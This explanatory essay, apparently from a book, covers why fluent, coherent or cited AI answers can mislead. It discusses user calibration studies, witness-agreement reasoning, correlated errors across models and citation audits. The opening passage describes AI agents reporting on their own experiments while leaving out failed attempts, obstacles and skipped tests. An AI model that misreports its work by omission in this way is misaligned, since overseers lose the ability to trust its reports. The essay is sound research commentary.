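If there is no real effect and each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance (g) of producing a convincing result anyway, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts does so is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Even if a real effect were certain to produce a convincing result, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.33, or about 3. A reader who started at 50% and thought there had been only one attempt, with a likelihood ratio of 45, would be 98% sure that the effect was real. A reader who started at 50% but knew about the other 19 attempts would be 75% sure.

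A write-up will mislead readers if it leaves out failed attempts, even if every claim in it is true and supported by a log of the successful one. This matters for AI agents, which can run many experiments and then write the report on their own work. Checking each sentence against its source won't expose the omission, because no sentence is wrong. A reader would need a complete record of the attempts, the obstacles that stopped the work, and the tests the agent skipped. Omissions are also harder to notice than hedges, which are visible in the text.

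### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well users can judge a model's uncertainty. They compared the probability the model assigned to an answer being right with the probability people gave after reading the model's explanation.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on ten academic subjects, such as physics and world history. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. For multiple choice, the researchers recorded the model's probability for the letter it chose. A short answer can be worded in many ways, so for the trivia questions they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true".

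The researchers chose 350 multiple-choice questions for each of the first two models and 336 trivia questions, spread fairly evenly from ones the model was unsure about to ones it was confident about. This made the questions harder than usual. The models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its normal explanation, but not its probabilities. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers scored these estimates and the model's probabilities in two ways.

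The first score is calibration error. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of estimates in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

If people were 90% confident about a group of answers and 60% were right, that group's error would be 0.30. The second score is discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A person can be well calibrated on average and still discriminate badly, for example by giving 60% to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time.

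| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, normal explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination** (0.5 is guessing) | | | |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, normal explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
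| People, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With normal explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. People were also far too confident in the answers to the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap was small for GPT-4o mini, partly because that model's own probabilities were too low. The more consistent finding is that the explanations gave people little idea which answers to doubt, whatever they thought of the model in general.

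We can also use these figures to test the claim that generation breaks the link between how convincing a text is and whether it is true. The score of 0.59 is above the 0.5 expected if there were no link, so a weak link remained. Some of it may have come from what people already knew, although those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject did no better.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. They showed the results to 179 other people. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34, while an answer without an explanation had about nine.

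People trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare answers. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that the researchers' analysis suggests is no more than chance. The extra 80 words or so made both right and wrong answers more persuasive. Length therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, but people treated it as stronger evidence than it was.

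Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why models with useful probabilities write misleading explanations. The first is that raters prefer detailed answers, so training on their preferences makes explanations more convincing than they should be. The second is that once a model has written its answer, it generates an explanation that fits the answer, as with the museum's thirtieth anniversary.

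### Hedges that follow the model's probabilities

People were least confident when the explanation began "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure", for all three models. In the second experiment, however, the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's probability. In one case GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together, but the short, unsure version of the explanation said that their velocities might differ. Hedges that carried no information lowered people's confidence, just as longer explanations raised it.

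The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the hedges had matched the model's probability. They kept only the estimates from people who had seen the "not sure" version when that probability was low, and only those from people who had seen the "sure" version when it was high. They treated the middle range the same way. Discrimination rose for all three models, and calibration error fell. For GPT-3.5, discrimination rose from 0.589 to 0.694, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the model's own 0.751.

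This result comes from a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose hedges consistently matched its probabilities. Someone who did might come to rely on the hedges more, or stop noticing them. The researchers also chose the boundaries between low, middle and high to get the best scores from the same data, which inflates the result. But averaged over all the boundaries they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination (0.649) and calibration error (0.203) were still better than with normal explanations. A third experiment, with 81 people, found similar improvements when GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their normal explanations in a more or less certain tone.

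Judging the model more accurately did not lead people to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not improve their answers, because people who learnt that an answer was doubtful did not know enough to choose a better one. Unlike real users, they could not look anything up. A hedge is probably most useful as a signal to check the answer, but the experiments were not designed to measure that.

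The likelihood ratio shows what a good hedge has to do. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it hedges 60% of the wrong ones but only 20% of the right ones. A hedged answer then has a 25% chance of being right, and an unhedged one has a chance of

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

This is the same 67% as with the careful and careless writers. Confident wording is evidence again because the model now uses it twice as often for right answers as for wrong ones. If the model hedged 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, an answer would have a 50% chance of being right with or without the hedge.

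Telling a model to express more doubt may therefore achieve little. Moon's small models abstained far more when the prompt gave them wording for it, but the level of confidence required barely affected whether they abstained. Designers can link the wording to a measured probability, as Steyvers and colleagues did, or colour the uncertain words. Either signal can be only as good as the probability behind it. Steyvers and colleagues also used questions with one short answer each. If a paragraph makes ten claims and only one, such as a date, is doubtful, readers would not know from a general warning at the end which claim to check.

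## When coherence is evidence of truth

Coherence is how well the parts of an output fit together, whereas fluency is how easily people can read it. "The museum opened in 1987 and celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in 2009" is fluent but incoherent, because the dates conflict. A researcher's field notes can be almost unreadable and still be coherent. Fluency makes statements seem truer without giving much reason to believe them. Coherence can be an excellent reason to believe them, depending on how the claims came to agree.

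### Why agreement between witnesses counts

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the modern argument to C. I. Lewis. In 1946 Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. No single report is strong evidence. But each witness could have told any of a huge number of false stories, so their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the story were false. Lewis compared that coincidence to drawing the one white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row.

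*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses a crime with ten suspects, one of whom is Smith, so the probability that Smith did it starts at 10%. Suppose that a witness names Smith 80% of the time if he is guilty and 20% of the time if he is innocent. (These two rates are made up.) If n independent witnesses all name Smith, Bayes' theorem gives

P(Smith did it, given n reports) = p × tⁿ / (p × tⁿ + (1 − p) × fⁿ)

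where p is the starting probability, t the true-report rate and f the false-report rate. One report raises the probability to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Two raise it to 64%, and three to 0.0512 / (0.0512 + 0.0072), or 88%.

In this formula, agreement raises the probability only if each witness has some credibility, meaning that t is greater than f. If witnesses name Smith 20% of the time whether or not he did it, the probability that he did it stays at 10% however many of them name him. The philosopher Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that enough agreement between independent witnesses could establish a story even if none of them had any initial credibility. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved him wrong under the standard definitions of probability theory. Huemer has since rejected those definitions and shown that, under looser ones, agreement between such witnesses could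 be evidence, though he has not shown that it would be.

The witnesses must also be independent, meaning that once we know whether Smith did it, one witness's report doesn't help us predict the next. If the second and third witnesses just repeat the first, they would name Smith whether or not he did it, so the probability stays at 31%. Even a one-in-ten chance that the other two copied the first lowers the probability after three reports from 88% to 69%.

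Lewis's huge number of false stories matters because it can lower f. Agreement is much stronger evidence when people who are wrong make different mistakes. In the example, witnesses are right 80% of the time, and when Smith is innocent, those who are wrong all name him, perhaps because he has a bad reputation. If they instead spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong suspects, f would be only 2.2%. One report would then raise the probability that Smith is guilty to 80%, and two would raise it to 99%.

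### When a better story is less likely

Claims can also fit together because one explains another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they are less likely to all be true, because one more claim could be false. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a similar example in 1994 to argue that coherence does not lead to truth.

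Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this ignores where the claims came from. Rick reported the claim about the penguin, and his report is itself evidence. The three claims together can be more probable after three reports than the first two were after two reports.

Even so, no measure of coherence can always rank stories by how probable they are. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003 for sources that are independent and somewhat credible. They found two sets of three claims where the first is more probable than the second if the sources are less reliable, and less probable if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure of coherence ranks higher, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing.

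These theorems do not refute Lewis's argument, since three independent witnesses against Smith are still better evidence than one. In computer simulations, the more coherent set was also usually the more probable one under most proposed measures of coherence. But a reader cannot work out how probable a story is from its coherence without knowing something about the sources.

Suppose a language model has written that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly. It may well add that Tweety is a penguin, because the words so far make "penguin" likely. Unless its training data contained something about this particular bird, the addition isn't based on a report like Rick's. Klein and Warfield's argument then applies in full, because the addition makes the answer more coherent but less likely to be entirely true.

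### Claims within one answer

The sentences of a generated answer are like witnesses who have heard all the earlier testimony. An answer might make three claims that point to Smith, where the model generated the second and third to fit the first. If the first claim raises a reader's confidence that it was Smith from 10% to 31%, the other two should leave it near 31%.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed how strong this dependence can be. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number is prime. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "yes" or "no" before writing any reasoning. They were often wrong, and then justified the wrong answer. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 9,677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9,685. The reason fit the answer, since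 a product of 13 and 745 would not be prime, but the model produced the reason only because it had already given that answer.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the same models about the false reasons in a new conversation, for example whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false reasons and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The correct answer to these checks was "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" could have raised both figures. Still, the models had information that counted against their explanations and wrote them anyway.

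Telling the models to think step by step greatly reduced wrong answers, and many current models reason before answering without being told to. They no longer commit to an answer early, but a mistake in the reasoning can still affect everything after it. Among the answers GPT-4 still got wrong after reasoning first, about 95% contained a false claim that it rejected when asked separately. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes similar conflicts in newer models. For instance, Gemini 2.5 gave an example that was supposed to have certain attributes, then denied that the example had all of them.

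### Agreement between repeated answers

Asking the same question again in a new conversation is a better test than looking for coherence within one answer, because the first answer is no longer in the model's context. A popular method called self-consistency does this many times and returns the most common answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) gives its rationale, which is close to Lewis's: several lines of reasoning can lead to the one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different answers.

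But repeated answers all come from the same model, so they are not independent witnesses in the sense the formula requires. Take the museum for which a model gave 1987 a probability of 40%, with the rest divided between two other years. Three answers would all agree only 12% of the time, so asking again would usually reveal the uncertainty. If the model instead gives 1987 a probability of 98%, all three answers will be 1987 about 94% of the time, whether or not the museum opened that year. Further answers improve the estimate of the model's probability but provide no new information about the museum.

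*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) supports this view. It tested five open models on two question sets, and in all ten combinations a fixed preference for one answer to each question was enough to explain the amount of wrong agreement.

Agreement between repeated answers is therefore only as useful as the model's probabilities. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to questions from graduate-level science and competition mathematics. 53 people on a graduate course had collected the answers, 50 per question in each run. For three OpenAI models in the GPT-4.1 family, the most common answer was more likely to be right when more of the answers agreed, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was highest for GPT-4.1 mini on the mathematics. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave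 the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those.

Shuffling the options on 48 of the multiple-choice questions reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, so its answers had agreed partly because it favored a particular letter, regardless of the science. The questions were also very hard for these models, which got only about half of the science ones right, and agreement should be a safer guide on easier questions. In a small test of a different model family, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, with a correlation of 0.74 and only 20% of its high-agreement answers wrong.

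When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, the error isn't necessarily easier to recognise in a better model. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that a model repeated in all 15 further answers to a question. Errors that varied from one answer to the next became much rarer in larger models, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Methods that look for disagreement between answers cannot find these repeated errors.

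Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models' answers with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, two wrong answers from the smaller of two models matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but asking again would be less likely to expose those that remained.

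### Several models and several agents

Evidence so far suggests that models with different parameters still tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence of truth than agreement between independent sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option much more often than chance would predict, and that more accurate models do this more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

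The pattern also appears on questions that aren't multiple choice. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those problems may be faulty, but the result shows why pairwise comparisons can understate the risk that every model is wrong at once.

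A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much a panel is worth. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1))

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes the panel worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

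Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim:

false agreement = f₁ × f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If both are 20% and the models are independent, both models accept 4% of false claims. The correlation between the models' written verdicts was about 0.25, which would double this to 8%. If the same correlation holds for true claims, two reports against Smith raise the probability to 49%, rather than 64%. In one set of tests that used the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy affected false agreement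 more than pairing different families did.

One result seems to point the other way. When Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, gave the same wrong answer every time, Meta's larger Llama3.1-70B also gave that answer every time in only 9.6% of cases. This figure leaves out cases in which Llama gave that answer only some of the time. The questions were also open-ended, so there were many ways to be wrong, which is when Lewis's argument works best. So a second model is probably a better check on a name or a date than on a choice between four options.

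AI agents can also be dependent because they read the same document. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two reports that are each right 70% of the time, on a question with two equally likely answers. If the reports agree, the probability that they are right is 84.5% when they are independent, but only 70% when one is a copy of the other. The reports can be word for word the same in both cases, so no method of combining them can give the correct probability each time without information about where they came from.

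Bara tested this with a small language model that read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave a slightly inaccurate account of the true revenue, and the model estimated the revenue from it. A program then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that fell to 26%, because the program treated each new reading as new evidence and made the range far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, it was 93%.

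Wording was little help in telling whether reports came from separate sources or shared one. In one test, a program estimated the number of sources behind four reports from how similar their explanations were. Changing only the style of the explanations raised its estimate by 1.4 sources. Increasing the real number of sources from one to four raised it by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from no change. A user who sees the same claim in several differently worded answers has the same difficulty, since all the answers may come from one press release. Tracing each answer's citations to the original source can sometimes show whether they do, though two documents may share a source that neither names.

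### What a contradiction proves

Contradiction is more informative than agreement, because two claims that contradict each other cannot both be true, whether or not they arose independently. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a user could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the real date. Contradictions like this are easier to find between answers than within one, because a fresh answer doesn't have to match the previous one.

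Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to find errors without an answer key. They ask a model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradictions reveal those six shared errors. In each of the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and the check can't distinguish them from correct answers. Models that rarely contradict themselves can therefore share many errors that this check won't find.

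### Invented explanations in people's reasons

Readers rarely calculate any of this, and they may not remember which claims came from where. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies, in which the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Participants chose a medication after reading standard information and a reply from an AI system. The researchers varied the severity of the hallucinations in the reply.

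In the first study, with 295 people, more severe hallucinations changed how participants understood one of the risks and how they weighed a medicine's speed of action against how long it lasts. They also made participants more likely to confuse what the AI system had told them with what they had read elsewhere. This confusion was greatest when the hallucination was an invented causal mechanism.

In the second study, 242 people talked through their decisions aloud. When the hallucinations were more severe, they used more of the false content in their reasons, relied less on the original information and questioned the reply less. When they later recalled the exchange, they were also worse at working out where claims had come from. The effects on what they passed on to others and on their later reflections were more limited.

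People may absorb a mechanism especially easily because it makes other facts fit together. They can also use it to explain a choice. But the studies varied the severity of the hallucinations, not their coherence, so they don't show that coherence caused the effect.

The confusion about sources also matters because a person has to remember who made each of two claims to judge whether they are independent. Suppose someone accepts an invented mechanism from a chatbot, forgets where it came from, and asks the chatbot about the medicine again a week later. If the chatbot gives the same mechanism, it will seem to confirm something the person already knew.

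## Citations as a sign of support

If the chatbot had put a citation beside the invented mechanism, the person could have opened the cited page and discovered the error when the page didn't mention the mechanism. But a citation also affects people who never open the page and see only the mark beside the sentence.

A footnote in a scholarly article is reasonable evidence that the source supports the claim, even if the reader doesn't check the source. The author has probably read it, and a reader who looks it up could expose a careless citation. A language model has no reputation to lose, and its developer's reputation depends little on any single citation.

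As with fluent wording, a citation is evidence that a claim is supported only if supported claims have citations more often than unsupported ones do. If a system cites something after every sentence, as Khan and Bhuyan told theirs to, its unsupported claims have citations too, so the presence of a citation can't help readers tell which claims to doubt. They can only rely on how often that system's citations support its claims overall, which several teams have measured.

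### How often citations hold up

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. A reader who assumed, without opening a citation, that it supported its sentence would have been wrong about one time in four.

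Some failures were subtle. One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it cited was only about the telescope confirming that such a planet exists. Liu and colleagues also found that answers tended to seem more helpful when their citations were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. They suspect that some engines copied closely from the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text. Four engines are too few to show whether this holds generally.

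A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because the source doesn't back the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write investment reports, gives an example of each. One report correctly put the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys at $35 billion, but cited a web address that appears never to have existed. Another stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the official page on the case. That page exists, but its timetable gives the closing date as 3 November. Readers who click the first link will notice the problem at once, but they will notice the wrong date only if they find the timetable.

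Invented references seem to be most common when a model has no search tool. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without retrieval for references in four fields, including structural engineering and biomedicine, and looked up each reference in three scholarly databases. The share that matched no known work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little high, because eight of 75 unmatched references turned out to be real when checked further. GPT-5-mini did far better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

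Agreement between models was a useful sign that a reference was real. When at least three of Naser's models cited the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time. Lewis's argument about witnesses would predict this, since models inventing titles independently would rarely produce the same one. Invented references have nonetheless reached courts and journals.

Systems that search the web also invent references. Rao and colleagues tested eight ordinary search assistants and two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Across both agents, 10.7% of the cited web addresses were dead and had no archived copy, compared with 4.8% for the search assistants. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cited 113 addresses per question, 13.3% of them apparently invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question, 3.5% of them apparently invented.

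Web archives miss many pages, so some of these addresses may once have worked. But for four of OpenAI's search assistants, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, as one would expect if the model made them up instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models a program that tests links, and dead links fell to under 1% of citations. Invented links may therefore become rare as developers add such checks. It is much harder to check automatically whether a live page supports the claim.

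Recent audits still find many claims without adequate support. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, the citations did not verify 10% to 20% of the claims in the agents' reports. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit in which Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 separate claims to be insufficiently supported.

The AI start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches for the *New York Times* to assess AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of many results pages. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully back rose from 37% to 56%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, the questions came from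 a standard factual test, so they may not resemble ordinary searches.

| Source of the figure | Systems | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | Ten models without search | Reference matches no known work | 11–57% |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten systems with search, mostly models of 2024–25 | Dead link with no archived copy | 3–13% |
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, early 2023 | Citation does not support its sentence | 25.5% |
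| Liu and colleagues | The same | Sentence lacks full support from its citations | 48.5% |
| *Deep FinResearch Bench* | Research agents, 2026 | Claim not verifiable from its citations | 10–20% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reported in 2026 | Claim insufficiently supported | 11% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews with Gemini 3, February 2026 | Correct answer not fully backed by linked pages | 56% |

It would be a mistake to read the table as showing that citations improved after 2023 and then got worse. Oumi counted whole answers, whereas Xu and colleagues counted single claims, and an answer fails if any of its claims does. Suppose that each claim has an 89% chance of adequate support, independently of the others. An answer with seven claims is then fully supported with a probability of

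0.89⁷ ≈ 0.44

so 56% of such answers would fail. This happens to be Oumi's figure for Gemini 3, although the two audits may have covered quite different systems. The rise from 37% to 56% could therefore mean that Gemini 3 cited worse sources, or simply that it packed more claims into each answer.

A source can exist, support the claim and still have no evidence behind it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran an AI-detection program on the pages these systems cited. The program flagged about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page may be accurate, but a reader who opens one to check a generated claim still has to check that page's own sources.

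### The same answer with and without references

To measure how references affect trust, researchers have to keep the rest of the answer the same. Li and Aral (2025) did this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 US adults, a sample that broadly matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. In January 2024 they collected Google's generated answers to nine queries, such as whether more gun control leads to less crime and how often adults need vaccines. They randomly assigned the participants to six groups of about 800 and showed them these answers in March and April.

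One group saw the plain text and learned that generative AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result and learned that AI had not written it. The other four groups saw the AI answer with one addition each:

- clickable references;
- coloured highlighting to show which statements were more or less certain;
- a short explanation, adapted from Google's own, of how AI search works and where it can fail;
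- a line stating what percentage of users had found such information helpful, which the researchers had made up.

Participants used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

| Version shown | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
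|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | Plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References | Plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad reference | All references valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting | Plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only low certainty highlighted | High and low certainty highlighted | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Explanation | Plain AI answer | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
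| Negative feedback | Positive feedback | −0.21 | −0.29 |

References made people trust the answer more, although the text was identical. The effect was small, about 0.07 standard deviations, which is less than the effect of a clear typeface on how true statements seem. It was larger for people without a college degree, and about the same for people who often used generative AI as for people who never did. The slight advantage in trust for ordinary search results is doubtful, because it disappeared when Li and Aral tested it by reshuffling the group assignments, while the effect of references remained.

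Li and Aral also conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid. In seven of the nine answers, they sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and this made no significant difference to trust. People whose first answer contained a bad link didn't trust that answer significantly less either, although they were spending the most time on each page at that point. But the other links in the altered answers were still good, so the experiment shows that people fail to notice one bad link among several and doesn't show how they would react if every link were bad.

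Google's own answer about government policy to fight inflation mistakenly included measures against *deflation*, such as higher spending and tax cuts, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding references significantly raised trust in this answer, though the article's title should have lowered it. The effect was also clear for answers about jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police, but not for the other six.

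The result for highlighting needs more care. Li and Aral conclude that it lowers trust whether the confidence shown is high or low. But no group saw only high-confidence highlighting. Each participant in the highlighting group saw some answers with both green (more certain) and orange (less certain) statements, and some with orange alone. If half the answers were of each sort, the effect of the mixture (m) and the effect of orange alone (o) follow from two figures in the results:

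(m + o) / 2 = −0.157
o − m = −0.338

This gives o = −0.326 and m = +0.012, so orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while the mixture made almost no difference. A somewhat uneven split would hardly change this. The figures are good evidence that warnings lower trust, but not that signs of confidence lower it too.

The researchers coloured a statement orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and told participants that orange meant Google Search had found either content likely to differ from the statement or nothing relevant. It is sensible to trust an answer less after learning this. References, by contrast, raised trust even though people who didn't open them learned nothing new about the text. Unlike the hedges in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the colours weren't based on a model's probabilities, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to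 colours that were.

The explanation did not change trust on average, even though it mentioned that AI search can misrepresent facts. It raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it also described the safeguards. The feedback had a larger effect than the references, although a percentage for a whole topic is very weak evidence about a particular answer.

### Random citations and long lists

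A harsher test is to attach links unrelated to the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, did this in March 2024 with 303 people, who each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. The researchers then searched Google for pages that matched the finished answer, much as commercial systems can attach citations after settling on an answer (*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, 2026). Some participants saw these links, and others saw links found for earlier participants' questions.

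Users' average trust rating was 7.73 out of 10 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation, and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant, so most of the increase came from having any citation.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their statistical model supports this less strongly than their summary suggests. In the model, having a citation added 0.39 points and the citation being random subtracted 0.27, leaving a net gain of about 0.12 to 0.13 points for random citations. That gain is small given that each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. The standard errors are probably too low, because the analysis treated 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

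The loss of 0.27 points is puzzling because most participants had no way of knowing that a link was random. They saw only a bracketed number unless they moved the mouse over it to display the web address, which they did for fewer than 10% of cited answers. When they did look at a random link, they still gave the answer 7.55 on average. Because lookups were rare and the drop was modest, they can account for less than a tenth of a point. Much of the rest may be a chance difference between the 87 people given random links and the 110 given relevant ones. If so, the effects of random and relevant citations were more similar than the model's estimate.

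Both experiments used answers from early 2024, and neither asked people to choose between answers. Search Arena, a public website, provides more recent data on choices. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and vote for the one they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes on 13 models from March to May 2025. They used a standard model of paired choices:

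P(answer A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + β × d))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two systems, and d is the normalised difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning, with zero meaning no association.

People tended to prefer the answer with more citations (β = 0.21). The researchers then had a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and label each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong systems, a one-unit advantage in either would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

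Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many citations may also be longer or more thorough, and people preferred longer answers too (β = 0.33). A model assigned the labels and will have made some mistakes. Still, if visitors had been reading the sources, supporting citations should have counted for much more than irrelevant ones. The experiments make it more plausible that the citations themselves influenced some votes, though they can't show how many.

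Visitors did respond to which sites an answer cited. Answers citing technical sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and those citing Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question. For one question about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages instead. A website's name can therefore be useful even to someone who doesn't open the page, because it gives a rough idea of whether the page could contain the answer.

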